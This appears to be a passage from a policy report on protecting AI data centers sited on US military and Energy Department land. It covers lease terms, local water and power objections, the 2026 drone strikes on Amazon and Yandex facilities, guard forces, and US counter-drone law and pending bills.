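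The Air Force is the clearest about how workers will get to data centers on its land. Where it can, it will "move the fence" so that they can reach the site without going through base security. Otherwise, builders and operators will have to meet the base's security requirements. Moving the fence makes sense for the base because it keeps thousands of construction workers outside, but it would also leave the data center outside the perimeter, on military land that is no longer behind the base's gates.

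The public notice for the Army's first competition contains no replacement for the rules on investors in Biden's order. A company with a foreign parent can evidently still get an enhanced use lease. In January 2026 the Army awarded South Korean-owned Hanwha Defense USA a contract to build a $1.3 billion munitions factory at Pine Bluff under such a lease. South Korea is an ally, so the award is weak evidence of how the Army would treat an investor from a less friendly country.

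| | Army, four bases | Air Force, five bases | Army, nine bases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical protection | Bidder submits a plan; notice sets no minimum | Silent in its published answers | No reported term |
| Tenant access | Silent in the notice | Separate fence if feasible, otherwise base security rules | No reported term |
| Foreign ownership | Silent in the notice | Silent in its published answers | No reported term |

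The table covers the notice for the first competition, the Air Force's published answers and press reports on the nine-base offer. The full solicitations and leases are much longer and may fill some of the gaps, but the terms the services publicized are about money, electricity and water.

Some members of Congress have tried to add security terms by law. In June 2026 the Army objected to two proposals that would limit Chinese-sourced equipment in defense-related data centers. According to Bloomberg Law's *US Army Warns Lawmakers Draft Legislation Risks Data Center Push* (2026), an unnamed senior official told reporters that American industry does not yet make some of the components, so the limits could make it difficult to build on bases at all. The objection confirms that a data center on an American base may depend on Chinese parts, which Harris and Harris had described as a security weakness.

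### Objections and the Army's replies

Many of the objections come from El Paso, where local people have little say over what the Army builds on its own land. Fitzgerald told reporters that the Army was looking for "common ground" with city leaders, but it was not asking residents whether they wanted the data center. Elsewhere, voters in ten states passed 46 of 47 ballot measures restricting data centers in the November 2026 midterms, according to In These Times. The Army's first notice requires tenants to obey "applicable" local laws but does not specify which ones apply on a federal base. The Goshute tribe near Dugway is counting on local zoning law to apply, since it has asked Tooele County to oppose any zoning request for the project.

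The Army says it is consulting residents. Bidders in the first competition had to explain how they would gauge local sentiment, and the Army and Carlyle held a public listening session in El Paso. Veronica Escobar, who represents the city in Congress, acknowledged this outreach in a May 21, 2026 letter to the Secretary of the Army, *Rep. Escobar Letter to SECARMY on Fort Bliss Data Center*, but argued that engagement means little if the Army has already made the main decisions. The Army expected to finish its environmental review by the end of the year, but told residents that details about energy and water were too preliminary to discuss.

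Water is the main worry at both sites. The Army's solicitation rates El Paso's water risk as "extremely high". Most of Fort Bliss's water comes from wells on the base that draw on the Hueco Bolson aquifer, which is also the city's main source. Fitzgerald promised the data center would be "water neutral", meaning it would replace as much water as it used. The Texas Tribune found that nobody had explained how, although a desalination plant that the Army and the city's water utility jointly own might help.

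The Goshute tribe, which has 134 enrolled members, fears that the Dugway project will deplete or contaminate its only source of water. It expects the site to discharge up to 250,000 gallons of salty wastewater a day. In a fact sheet, the Army promises only that the design will "minimize strain on public utilities", which does not address the tribe's concern about groundwater. The nine-base offer addresses groundwater more directly by instructing developers to avoid aquifers and prefer sources such as reused industrial water.

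The Army's plans do not yet support its promise about electricity. In March it said developers would build their own power and water systems, "without burdening public systems", according to DefenseScoop's *Army picks companies to build commercial data centers*. A month later officials repeated that El Paso's bills would not rise, but also said El Paso Electric might build the power plant. If a utility builds a plant for one very large customer and that customer leaves or uses less power than planned, the utility's other customers can be left with the cost. Escobar asked for detailed projections and enforceable commitments. The November offer is also firmer on this point, because it excludes any data center that comes without a power plant.

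The city and county may gain some tax revenue. They cannot tax the federal land, but section 2667 lets state and local governments tax a tenant's interest in it, which could include the buildings. How much they collect will depend on whether Carlyle or the Army owns them. Jason Walter, an economist at the University of Tulsa, told DefenseScoop that rent in kind could leave local governments worse off on taxes, and they may also have to provide more infrastructure.

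Escobar's letter also objected to the site's location at the edge of Fort Bliss, beside the fence and near homes. Army representatives said that building farther inside the base would interfere with training and testing. Escobar found this hard to believe because the base is larger than Rhode Island. The parcels at Fort Hood and Fort Bragg in the first competition are also near homes, some within half a mile, according to Nieberg.

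By then, two months after choosing the developer and the plot, the Army had still not completed its anti-terrorism and force protection assessments for Fort Bliss. Escobar warned of a "soft target" beside a residential neighborhood and asked for a classified briefing on the threats and the Army's plans for them. The Army can still change the walls, fence and guard posts in response to the assessments. If they show that the data center is too close to the road, however, the Army will have to reconsider a choice of land that it has already justified.

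## What drone and missile strikes did to data centers in 2026

Iranian drones had damaged Amazon data centers in two Gulf countries by May 2026, when Veronica Escobar asked the Army about threats to the Fort Bliss site. These were apparently the first deliberate air strikes on data centers in any war, according to *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026). Russia and Ukraine attacked each other's data centers that autumn. Most of what the public knows about the damage comes from the owners' notices to customers, which describe the failed services in detail but don't give the number of drones or the equipment they hit.

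### The March strikes on Amazon

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business, rents computing and storage to other organizations. At about 4:30 p.m. local time on March 1, what Amazon called "objects" struck one of its data centers in the United Arab Emirates and started a fire. Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026), a page from an outage-monitoring service, preserves a notice Amazon posted about five hours later. The fire department shut off both the building's power and its generators while it fought the fire, so backup power could not keep the data center running. Amazon then had to wait for permission to restore the electricity.

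Amazon identified the objects as drones nearly 36 hours after the strike, in a notice on Pingoru's page for Bahrain. Drones had hit two facilities in the Emirates directly, and another had struck near a facility in Bahrain. Kahn wrote of "drones or missiles", but Amazon mentioned only drones in its notice.

Amazon's notice lists structural damage, disrupted power and, at some sites, water damage from fire suppression. Water can ruin servers in parts of a building the explosion didn't reach. The Bahrain facility lost power although the drone missed it, and Amazon said recovery there would require repairs to the building and its cooling and power systems. Kahn quotes Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace as saying that knocking out some of the chillers can take a data center fully offline. That may have happened in the Gulf, but Amazon's notices are too general to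 confirm it.

The outages spread to banks, payment services, delivery apps and business software across the region. EnterpriseAM, a business news site that was itself an AWS customer, listed the ride-hailing company Careem and the food delivery company Talabat among those that lost service and recovered. EnterpriseAM moved its own website to AWS servers in another region and replaced the missing data by hand from its office systems. The American military uses AWS, and Iranian media cited this as a reason for the Bahrain attack, but no outsider has established whether the strikes affected military work.

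### Why nearby backups failed

Amazon groups its data centers into regions and divides each region into at least three availability zones. Each zone consists of one or more data centers with their own power and network connections. The zones in a region are some distance apart but within 100 kilometers of one another, so data can pass between them almost instantly (Chan 2026, *Iran’s revenge*). If one zone fails, the others take over its work.

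This arrangement worked on March 1, when only one of the three Emirati zones was down and Amazon said customers who ran their applications in several zones were not affected. By the March 3 notice, a second zone was also "significantly impaired". The third was still running, but some of its services had problems because they depended on the other two. Mike Chapple, an IT professor at the University of Notre Dame, told Chan that losing several data centers at once can leave too little capacity for all the work.

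Having several zones protects customers very well against accidents. If each of three zones has a 1 percent chance of being down on any given day, for unrelated reasons, two or more will be down on about 0.03 percent of days, or roughly one day in nine years. But an enemy attacks several zones at the same time and for the same reason, and a drone that can reach one zone can probably reach another 100 kilometers away. *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* (Christian 2026) also concludes that standard cloud redundancy failed because the attacks damaged several sites at once.

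Christian describes the disruption as regional and global, while Chan, writing on March 3, called it localized and limited. The named customers are evidence of a serious regional outage, but there is less evidence of a global one. AWS operates 39 regions, most of them far from the Gulf.

Amazon's engineers changed the software of its main storage service so that it could run on the equipment that still worked, without waiting for the buildings to be repaired. They also repaired damaged database tables and prioritized the tools customers needed to copy their data out. Amazon advised customers to leave the two Gulf regions and suggested moving to the United States, Europe or Asia Pacific.

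### Later damage in Bahrain and Amazon's changing estimates

Drones disrupted Amazon's Bahrain cloud region again in late March. Amazon confirmed the disruption on March 24 but gave no details of any damage, according to Arab News' *Amazon’s cloud arm says Bahrain service disrupted after drone attacks* (2026). News On AIR's *Iran strikes Amazon Web Services facility in Bahrain* (2026) reports a further strike on April 1, though the evidence for it is less direct. According to Pattanaik's *Amazon’s Bahrain cloud centre hit in Iran strike, reports say* (2026), Bahrain's interior ministry confirmed a fire at a company's facility after an Iranian attack but did not name the company, and an unnamed source told the Financial Times that it was Amazon.

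In early March, Amazon reported damage to one facility in Bahrain. *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) reports that by September the damage extended to several of the country's availability zones and had effectively taken Amazon's whole Bahrain cloud region offline.

Amazon's recovery time estimates grew from hours to months. The April estimate comes from Arab News' *Amazon says restoring damaged Middle East cloud operations to take months* (2026), the September finding from Haranas, and the rest from the notices Pingoru copied.

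| Date in 2026 | Place | What Amazon expected or found |
|---|---|---|
| March 1 | UAE, first zone hit | Several hours to restore connectivity |
| March 2, midday | Bahrain | Many hours |
| March 2, late afternoon | Bahrain | At least a day |
| March 3 | Both countries | "Prolonged" recovery, no date |
| April 30 | Both countries | Several months |
| September 15 | UAE, first zone hit | Data and services held only there cannot be restored |

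The first and last rows are about the same zone, mec1-az2. An owner evidently cannot judge such damage on the first day, while the fire department still controls the building. The later strikes in Bahrain explain some of the delay there, but they do not explain the error about the Emirati zone.

On April 30, Amazon still considered its Emirates region unable to support applications reliably. Its status page listed 37 services there as disrupted, according to Khaleej Times' *Amazon says damaged UAE cloud region recovery to take several months* (2026), although some customers' work continued to run normally. Pingoru marks both incidents as resolved on April 21, after about 50 days, but that date is misleading, partly because Amazon had begun updating affected customers privately in early March.

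In September 2026, Amazon was still unable to restore its Bahrain cloud facility and one of its data zones in the UAE, according to Hindustan Times' *Amazon's AWS unable to restore Bahrain cloud facility, one UAE data zone* (2026). The company was replacing the damaged infrastructure and promised an update "in the coming months". The buildings had been out of use for more than six months, with no published date for reopening.

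### The Russian strikes on Ukrainian data centers

Russian strikes damaged at least six Ukrainian data centers in late September 2026, along with equipment belonging to the telecommunications companies Kyivstar and Ukrtelecom. *Ukraine strikes third Yandex data center, disrupting digital services across Russia* (Antoniuk, 2026) lists MiroHost, Parkovy, Data Group, Utels and Pautina among the operators. A strike on September 23 disrupted fixed-line internet for about 100,000 households in and around Kyiv.

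These attacks are less useful as engineering evidence than the Gulf ones because Antoniuk's account does not separate damage to the data centers from damage to telephone and internet networks, or specify the weapons. It does establish the order of events. Moscow claimed the data centers were supporting Ukraine's armed forces, and President Volodymyr Zelensky described Ukraine's own strikes in October as a response in kind.

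### Three Yandex data centers in four days

Yandex, Russia's largest technology company, runs a search engine, taxis, food delivery, payments and a cloud business. On the night of October 7, Ukrainian drones set fire to its data center in Sasovo, southeast of Moscow, and shut it down completely. The Insider's *Ukrainian drones hit Yandex site in first major attack* (2026) reports that the site is inside a machine-tool plant, but two more strikes on Yandex sites within days, and Zelensky's acknowledgment, make it very unlikely that the plant was the target.

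Yandex moved work from Sasovo to its other data centers, which were still running normally. But the monitoring group NetBlocks measured the company's connectivity at around 70 percent of its usual level (Antoniuk, 2026, *Major Yandex data center in Russia hit by Ukrainian drone strike*). Cloud customers also had trouble adding computing capacity.

On October 9 Yandex confirmed a strike on its Kaluga data center, southwest of Moscow. The company said it had completely lost several modules, or sections, of the site, according to Meduza's *Several modules of Yandex’s data center in Russia completely knocked out* (2026). A third strike shut down the data center in Vladimir, east of Moscow, on October 11. By then Ukraine had hit three of Yandex's six data centers and stopped two of them entirely.

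People lost access to email, taxis, food orders and payments, and some voice-controlled home devices stopped responding. The failures also disrupted companies that rented Yandex's servers, including retailers, internet providers and the Russian part of TikTok. Yandex Cloud had about 64,000 customers, but the company has not revealed how many the attacks affected. After the Vladimir strike, it advised customers not to rely only on switching between parts of its own cloud, much as Amazon had advised in March. It also arranged for three competing providers to take in customers who needed to move.

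The business daily Vedomosti reported in *«Яндекс» после атак на дата-центры восстановил ключевые функции всех сервисов* (2026) that Yandex had restored the key functions of all its services by October 29, three weeks after the first strike. However, replacement equipment could take up to six months to arrive, according to The Insider's *Replacing equipment at Yandex data centers damaged by Ukrainian drones* (2026). This forecast comes from one unnamed industry source in the newspaper Kommersant.

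By November 10, Yandex had restored access to 97.16 percent of its cloud customers' data and given up on the other 2.84 percent, because the equipment was too badly damaged and those customers had no backups on the platform. Meduza's *Yandex admits it cannot restore nearly 3% of customer data* (2026) estimates the loss at roughly 100,000 terabytes. Customers who used Yandex's backup tools lost nothing. Yandex has since turned backups on by default and is spreading its cloud over new, separate sites, according to ServerNews' *Доступ более чем к 97 % данных Yandex Cloud восстановлен* (2026). Users of its consumer file storage could again reach 99.99 percent of their files by December 2, according to Vedomosti's *«Яндекс» рассказал, как проходило восстановление после атак ВСУ на ЦОДы* (2026).

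The strikes also hit data centers that housed supercomputers used to train AI. Sasovo reportedly held two of Yandex's three supercomputers, and Vladimir held the third, Galushkin, one of the most powerful in Russia. All three use Nvidia A100 chips, which the Council on Foreign Relations expects Russia to have trouble replacing. Immediately after the strikes, Yandex would not say whether the machines were damaged. By late October it had moved all three to a new location, so at least some of the hardware must have been worth saving, but it is unclear how much still works.

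### Sberbank and the later Russian cases

On October 14 The Insider reported a drone attack on a data center that Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, was building in the Saratov region. The unfinished site had no customers, so the attack did not cause an outage like Yandex's. A large campus is exposed to attack for a year or more before it opens, and protection that arrives with the computers leaves it undefended during construction. Public accounts do not establish how much the attack set the project back.

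Ukraine kept attacking Russian digital infrastructure. Euronews' *Ukraine hits Russian data centres in blow to Moscow's AI capabilities* (2026) reports an attack on a server farm of the social network VKontakte, and The Insider's *Russian government urges strategic data centers to move underground* (2026) reports a strike on Federal Tax Service facilities in the Nizhny Novgorod region. So far, little detail is available about damage or repair after these later attacks.

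### Repair costs and insurance

Neither Amazon nor Yandex gave a repair cost in the notices that describe the damage. Amazon suspended billing in the affected regions, so it lost revenue as well as equipment. On October 29, Yandex withdrew its forecasts for 2026 revenue and earnings, citing the attacks. It had expected revenue to grow by about 20 percent, according to Meduza's *Yandex withdraws annual revenue forecast after Ukrainian strikes on data centers* (2026). The withdrawal shows that Yandex could not estimate the effect of the attacks, which may not have been large. Yandex's shares fell about 4 percent after the Kaluga strike.

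The first Emirati zone had been out of action for 198 days when Amazon gave up on its data. In Epoch AI's cost model, owning and running the reference campus costs $8.5 billion a year, so an outage of that length would cost roughly $4.6 billion, or 9 percent of the campus's price, before any repairs. This assumes the whole campus stops and the owner saves nothing on electricity or staff, so the true figure would be somewhat lower.

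There is little firm evidence about insurance. The Council on Foreign Relations mentions that insuring data centers in the Gulf has become more expensive but does not say by how much. On October 10, Yandex shifted part of the risk to its customers by changing its terms of service so that it would not be liable if drone strikes or other attacks kept it from meeting its obligations. A customer under such terms may have to buy its own insurance or pay for a second provider, and neither expense would appear in the data center owner's accounts.

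### What carries over to an American campus

The evidence about damage is the part that best applies to American data centers, which also depend on outdoor cooling and electrical equipment. Firefighters in Texas might also cut the power to a burning building. The Bahrain case suggests that a nearby explosion can be enough to shut down a site. The owner of the reference campus should therefore plan for a fire that cuts off the main power supply and the generators at the same time, and for water in halls that the weapon missed.

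The repair times are a less reliable guide for American sites. Amazon was working in a region where attacks continued for at least a month, and Yandex had to replace equipment under export controls. An American owner could probably begin repairs sooner after a single attack, but might wait just as long for a transformer. Six months is a reasonable planning assumption for a badly damaged building, although no case shows how quickly an owner could rebuild in peacetime.

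Size is a bigger difference. The three Yandex sites had a combined capacity of about 115 megawatts, less than Epoch's estimate of 147 megawatts for a single building at Abilene. The reference campus has almost nine times the capacity of all three sites together. Drones that stopped an entire Yandex site might stop only one building on the reference campus, or all of them if they hit shared power equipment. Without knowing how many drones reached each Yandex site, nobody can work out from these cases how many it would take to stop a gigawatt campus.

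A large training run would also be harder to move than the work of Amazon's Gulf customers, most of whom recovered by moving to data centers elsewhere that had room for them. A run that fills a gigawatt campus would need another campus of that size, with enough power and cooling, and its owner would have to interrupt whatever was already running there. Yandex moved its AI supercomputers after an attack, but three supercomputers are a much smaller load than $34 billion of servers.

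A developer should find it easier to avoid permanent data loss at a training campus. A trillion-parameter model stored at two bytes per parameter takes up two terabytes, compared with the 100,000 terabytes that Yandex's customers may have lost. The developer can keep copies of the weights and of a training run's progress at another site, far enough away that one attack is unlikely to reach both. Spies could steal these copies, so the second site would need the same protection against theft as the first.

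The 2026 cases are weakest as evidence of how likely an attack on American soil is. No hostile state could reach Texas from its own territory with the drones that Iran and Ukraine used. It would have to use longer-range weapons, launch from a ship or smuggle drones into the country. The cases also cannot show what share of drones got through, because they come from outage reports, which omit attacks in which defenders shot down every drone.

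The well-documented cases also leave out the smallest and largest weapons. Amazon attributed its damage to military drones, which carry far more explosive than the $3,000 aircraft Larry Fink described, and none of the cases is clearly a missile strike. An American owner would have to use other evidence to estimate the damage from a hobby drone, or from a ballistic missile in a war with China.

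## Guards, fences and the legal power to stop drones

An attacker inside the United States would most likely reach a campus on foot, in a vehicle or with a small drone launched nearby. Guards and fences can stop people and vehicles, but drones fly over them, and American law lets few organizations bring a drone down. Putting a data center on federal land changes who guards it and who may act against a drone above it, but how much depends on the lease and the local commander's orders.

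### What a federal boundary changes

Trespassing on private land is usually a minor offense under state law, but on a military base it is a federal crime. Section 1382 of Title 18 allows up to six months in prison for anyone who enters a base for a forbidden purpose or returns after an officer has ordered them out. The Energy Department's trespass law allows up to a year if a fence or wall surrounds the site. These penalties are too light to deter a saboteur, but the laws give guards grounds to detain an intruder who hasn't damaged anything yet.

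The military trespass law can apply outside a base's fence. *United States v. Apel* (2014) concerned a protester beside a public highway that crosses Vandenberg Air Force Base. The Supreme Court held that the highway was part of the installation because the base commander had authority over the land. The law would therefore probably still cover a data center after the Air Force "moved the fence" to let workers in. But the data center would lose the identity checks and vehicle searches at the base's gates, which do more than the trespass law to keep attackers out.

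The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can also restrict flights over a site. Drone pilots who enter restricted airspace risk fines of up to $100,000, confiscation and criminal charges, according to *Drones and National Security* (Wakefield, Inman and colleagues, 2026). Private sites may soon be able to apply for their own restrictions under a rule the FAA proposed in May 2026. *Comments on the Department of Homeland Security and Department of Justice* (Crenshaw and Roberti, 2026), a US Chamber of Commerce filing, explains that applicants would have to describe the past 24 months of drone flights near the site. They would also need equipment to receive Remote ID, the identification signal that drones broadcast. A restriction keeps lawful pilots away, so guards can treat any drone they see as suspicious, but an attacker will ignore it and switch off the signal.

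A base also has armed police who patrol it and respond to emergencies, under a commander responsible for its security. A tenant benefits somewhat from having them nearby. A company on private land cannot use them, because federal law generally bars soldiers from policing civilians.

Defending the leased plot is a larger commitment. The commander would have to name the data center in the base's defense plan and assign people and equipment to it. A spokesman for the Pentagon's counter-drone task force told DefenseScoop in January 2026 that commanders are "fully empowered" to write these plans to suit their capabilities and threats. One commander could therefore include a tenant that another would leave out. If an attack threatened aircraft, ammunition and a commercial data hall, guards without orders to protect the hall would presumably defend the aircraft and ammunition instead. The public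 lease notices contain no commitment to issue such orders. The Army has the strongest reason to issue them at Fort Bliss, where some of the servers will be its own.

Military bases with troops and air defenses still get hit. Newsweek's *Trump administration expands federal effort to combat drone threats* (2026) cites an Associated Press count, through August, of more than 115 drone or missile strikes that were claimed by Iran or its allied militias and damaged structures at 26 bases and other sites holding American equipment. Bases in the United States have faced much less, but drones fly over them. The military reported 230 incursions in the year to September 2024 and about 420 the following year, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon expands counter-drone authorities beyond ‘fence line’* (2026).

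### A guard force built for nuclear material

The Energy Department's protective forces are the closest American model for guarding an industrial site against a military-style attack. At Savannah River, a contractor supplies armed officers whose main job is to prevent the theft or sabotage of nuclear material. Their special response teams are trained to retake a building from attackers.

The department plans these forces against a "design basis threat", a classified description of the attackers a site must be able to defeat. In outline, the attackers are a well-armed, well-trained group who are willing to die and may have help from an insider. The guards practice against mock attackers in "force-on-force" exercises.

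The model fits theft better than sabotage. Someone stealing plutonium has to get through several barriers and usually back out, which gives a response team time to arrive. A saboteur at a data center only has to reach a chiller or transformer, or see one well enough to shoot it. In 2013, gunmen outside the fence of the Metcalf substation in California damaged 17 transformers with rifles and escaped. A solid wall that hides the equipment would protect it from that kind of attack better than a response team would.

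Guards at a data center would also have less authority to shoot. Federal rules let Energy Department officers use deadly force to stop the theft of nuclear weapons or significant quantities of nuclear material. That permission doesn't cover computer chips, however expensive, so officers guarding them could generally use deadly force only if someone's life were threatened.

Guarding Savannah River costs very roughly $100 million a year. The site has more than 200 times the area of the Abilene campus, but most of the land is forest and the guards concentrate on a few buildings, so staffing is a better basis for scaling the cost than acreage. A post occupied around the clock needs 168 hours of work a week, or about five officers after allowing for leave and training. If the reference campus had 20 armed posts and each officer cost $200,000 a year, including equipment and supervision, the force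 would have 100 officers and cost $20 million a year.

| Guard force at the reference campus | Cost per year | Share of $8.5 billion annual cost | Equivalent outage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 armed posts | $20 million | 0.2 percent | Just under a day |
| Force as costly as Savannah River's | $100 million | 1.2 percent | About four days |

The last column uses Epoch AI's figure of about $23 million a day. Even the expensive force would pay for itself if it prevented one four-day outage of the whole campus each year. However, neither force could legally shoot down a drone unless its officers had separate authority.

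### Why a company cannot shoot down a drone

American law treats a drone as an aircraft, so destroying one in flight can be a federal felony under the same statute that protects airliners. Taking control of it by radio could break the laws on aircraft piracy and computer fraud, and intercepting its signals could break the wiretap laws. CUAS Hub's *Title 10 U.S. Code Section 130i* lists these statutes, along with one against interfering with satellites, which many drones use to navigate. Communications law also bans private jammers. The owner of the reference campus is therefore allowed to watch for drones but not to stop one that approaches the transformers.

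Even detecting drones has legal limits. A federal rule of July 2026 confirms that using radar, cameras, infrared and acoustic sensors requires no special authority, but it omits radio-frequency detectors, which track a drone through its control signals. Crenshaw and Roberti fear that this omission will discourage companies from using these detectors, and want the government to clarify that collecting a drone's position, speed and altitude is not wiretapping. Earlier, the *Domestic Counter Unmanned Aircraft Systems National Action Plan Legislative Proposal* (2022) would have let owners of critical infrastructure detect and track drones without risking prosecution under the wiretap laws.

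State and local police gained the power to act against drones on December 18, 2025, when President Trump signed the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2026. It includes the SAFER SKIES Act, which exempts trained officers from the wiretap and aircraft-destruction laws, as the law firm Fox Rothschild (2026) explains. These officers may jam, seize or destroy a drone that poses a credible threat to people, large events or critical infrastructure. They must use federally approved equipment and report each action within 48 hours.

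This is the main new protection for a campus on private land, but few police can provide it yet. Officers must train at a single FBI center in Huntsville, Alabama, and only 46 agencies had sent people through the course by July 2026. Certified officers would also have to be at the campus already, with their equipment running, because a hobby drone flying at 40 miles an hour covers two miles in three minutes.

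Police can avoid this problem by arresting attackers before they launch their drones, which requires good intelligence but no counter-drone equipment. Wakefield and colleagues cite the FBI's announcement that arrests had stopped a planned drone attack on a fight at the White House in June 2026.

### What the military and the Energy Department may do

The military's power to stop drones at home comes from section 130i of Title 10 of the U.S. Code, *Protection of certain facilities and assets from unmanned aircraft*. It lets the Defense Department track, jam, seize or destroy a drone that threatens a "covered facility or asset". To qualify, a site must be in the United States, pass a risk assessment and serve one of eleven listed missions, including nuclear deterrence, missile defense, special operations, the storage of explosive munitions, and major test ranges.

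Many of the bases offering land could qualify for the authority to stop drones. Dugway, Edwards and Arnold are test centers, and Blue Grass and Tooele store munitions. But none of the missions is commercial computing. A commander who may act against a drone threatening a munitions bunker might not have the authority to stop the same drone over a tenant's chillers a few miles away.

The fiscal 2026 act added a broader category that could cover a tenant's site. It includes other property that the department owns, leases or operates, if the public has no regular, unrestricted access and the Secretary finds the site "critical to the national defense". Land under an enhanced use lease still belongs to the military, so it appears to meet the ownership test even though the company owns the data center buildings. The Secretary would have to make the finding site by site and certify it to the Transportation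 Secretary, the Attorney General and Congress. The finding may be easy to justify for the Army's servers at Fort Bliss, but it would be harder for an Air Force site that mainly serves commercial customers.

New Pentagon guidance, which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed on December 8, 2025, lets commanders act against drones beyond a facility's fence line, at a distance it does not specify. Previously they could engage a drone only inside the fence, according to Breaking Defense. They may also now treat unauthorized surveillance of a designated facility as a threat. Under the guidance, the secretaries of the Army, Navy and Air Force decide which facilities are covered. Each facility's commander then plans its defense and coordinates with the FAA so that, for example, jamming does not disrupt a nearby airport. Congress has reason to doubt that the services will decide consistently, and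 the fiscal 2026 act ordered a report on how each one defines a covered facility, according to DroneLife.

A tenant's own guards do not gain these powers by working on a base. The law now allows contractors to use counter-drone equipment only if they are trained and working under a contract with the Defense Department, so a lease alone would not be enough. The Army could hire the tenant's security company to defend the plot, and the tenant could perhaps cover the cost through its rent.

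The Energy Department's power is narrower. The U.S. Code's *Protection of certain nuclear facilities and assets from unmanned aircraft* covers facilities that the National Nuclear Security Administration owns or has under contract, nuclear weapons plants, and national security laboratories. A data center at Savannah River has the strongest case for coverage because that agency is negotiating the lease, although Amentum would be a tenant and not its contractor in the usual sense. Paducah and Portsmouth are cleanup sites under a different part of the department and appear to fall outside the law. Idaho is harder to classify because it holds nuclear material but belongs to the department's nuclear energy office.

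| Who | Watch with radar and cameras | Intercept control signals | Jam, seize or destroy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private owner | Yes | Legally doubtful | No |
| Certified state or local police | Yes | Yes | Against a credible threat, with approved equipment |
| Military | Yes | Yes | To protect a covered facility |
| Energy Department | Yes | Yes | To protect a covered nuclear-security site |

The military's authority to stop drones expires on December 31, 2030, when the Army's leases would have decades left. Congress may well renew it, but a developer cannot count on the present terms lasting for the life of a campus.

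### The Critical Infrastructure Airspace Defense Act

Senator Tom Cotton of Arkansas wants to give some private owners the power to stop drones themselves. In CBS News' *Sen. Tom Cotton pushes bill to allow drones to be stopped*, he argues that hospitals, power plants and water works "can't remain sitting ducks". One case behind the bill is a 2020 drone crash near an electric substation in Pennsylvania. Federal investigators found that someone had apparently modified the drone to cause a short circuit.

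Representative Matt Van Epps introduced the U.S. House of Representatives' version of the *Critical Infrastructure Airspace Defense Act* (2026) on June 9, 2026. It would let an owner's employees or security contractors track, jam, seize or destroy a drone that posed a credible threat. The Department of Homeland Security would have to train and certify them first. They could use only equipment on an approved federal list and would have to coordinate with the FAA. The bill authorizes $250 million in grants for fiscal years 2027 to 2031, and the new power would end on September 30, 2031.

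The bill requires Homeland Security to cover nuclear power stations and key parts of the electric grid, but not data centers. The department could add a data center by designating it a high-risk site. A campus's own substation might qualify as a key part of the grid, but that would not necessarily let guards protect the data halls. The grants are also small. If they were spread over 100 sites, each site would get $2.5 million, or $500,000 a year.

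Daily Caller News Foundation presents the bill as help for BlackRock's data centers, citing Larry Fink's remarks in May. The bill's text gives limited support for that reading, because BlackRock's sites would have no automatic right to the grants or to the legal power to stop drones. An owner of the reference campus could afford the equipment without a grant, so the bill's main value to that owner would be the legal authority.

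The bill has gone to committee in both chambers, with no reported vote in either. The House version went to three committees, which gives opponents several places to delay it.

### Objections about aviation and private force

Pilots who fly drones legally have the most direct complaint. Commercial UAV News points out that the bill does not define a "credible threat", so a pilot inspecting a power line could lose an aircraft because of a security contractor's judgment. It also doubts that Homeland Security can set up a national certification program in the 180 days the bill allows, because five departments and agencies have to agree on it. Civil liberties groups worry about privacy because the equipment can intercept communications.

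Others worry that stopping drones could endanger passenger aircraft. Jamming can interfere with navigation, and a missed shot or falling drone can hit something else. Representative Rick Larsen, the senior Democrat on the House transportation committee, complained that the fiscal 2026 expansion minimized the FAA's role and had "lax safety guardrails", in a statement quoted by Unmanned Airspace. The Pentagon later lent a 20-kilowatt laser to Customs and Border Protection for use at Fort Bliss, a base due to host a data center, and the border agency tested it without coordinating with the FAA, according to Briefly's *Defending the Homeland*. A private guard force might also fail to warn the FAA, as these two federal agencies did.

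Supporters reply that the bill requires training, approved equipment and coordination with the FAA, and that utilities already face the threat. The government has since tried to fix the coordination problem. On November 9, 2026, the Transportation, Defense, Homeland Security, Energy and Justice Departments agreed on a joint process for evaluating counter-drone equipment. Newsroom America's *Five Federal Agencies Expand Counter-Drone Effort to Protect U.S. Airspace* (2026) reports that the FAA and its partners have also finished a safety assessment of the military's laser. These steps reasonably address concerns about the equipment, but they give private owners no new powers and leave "credible threat" undefined.

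Cotton's bill is weaker on accidents. It shields owners and guards from civil and criminal liability except for gross negligence or willful misconduct, so someone injured by falling debris could have no claim against a guard who was careless. The law on military counter-drone action sets out how victims can claim against the government. The bill treats a private guard's action as "Federal" for liability purposes but doesn't specify who would pay. Congress could improve it by naming the payer. It could also limit the first certifications to equipment that takes control of a drone and lands it, which is safer for bystanders than shooting it down.

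### The fiscal 2027 defense bills

The next defense authorization act would do more for bases than for private campuses. The clauses that Wakefield and colleagues highlight concern the military's own drones, its purchasing, and cooperation with Ukraine and Israel. None gives private owners legal power to stop drones. *FY27 NDAA Advances* (D'Urso, 2026) reports that the House Armed Services Committee also raised the problem of using expensive interceptors against large numbers of cheap drones.

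The Pentagon asked for $20.6 billion for counter-drone work in fiscal 2027, more than five times what it received the year before. Most of its drone and counter-drone request depended on a separate spending law. A House spending bill offered $1.4 billion for the joint counter-drone task force. This money could improve the defenses of a base with a data center on it, but a commander would still decide whether those defenses covered the data center.

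House appropriators also added language requiring scrutiny of proposed data centers on bases (Picon, 2026, *Appropriators weigh in on data centers, minerals loan*). Congress could use that scrutiny to ask who will defend the data centers.

The House passed its authorization bill 216 to 212 on July 22, 2026, a week after Senate Democrats blocked the Senate's version to protest the war with Iran (Lee, 2026, *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*). The House bill still needed Senate approval, which was less likely because House leaders had arranged to attach a voter identification bill that had already stalled in the Senate.

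### Whether data centers should be a critical infrastructure sector

The government recognizes 16 critical infrastructure sectors, such as energy and communications, and assigns each a lead agency. AI data centers have no sector of their own. American Security Project's *Securing the Stack* (2026) argues that they should become the seventeenth sector, because they now fall under several sectors with different lead agencies and nobody is in charge of the national response when one is attacked. The president could make the change by amending the 2024 memorandum that lists the sectors. The proposal would cover the largest sites, as defined by the threshold in Trump's July 2025 permitting order.

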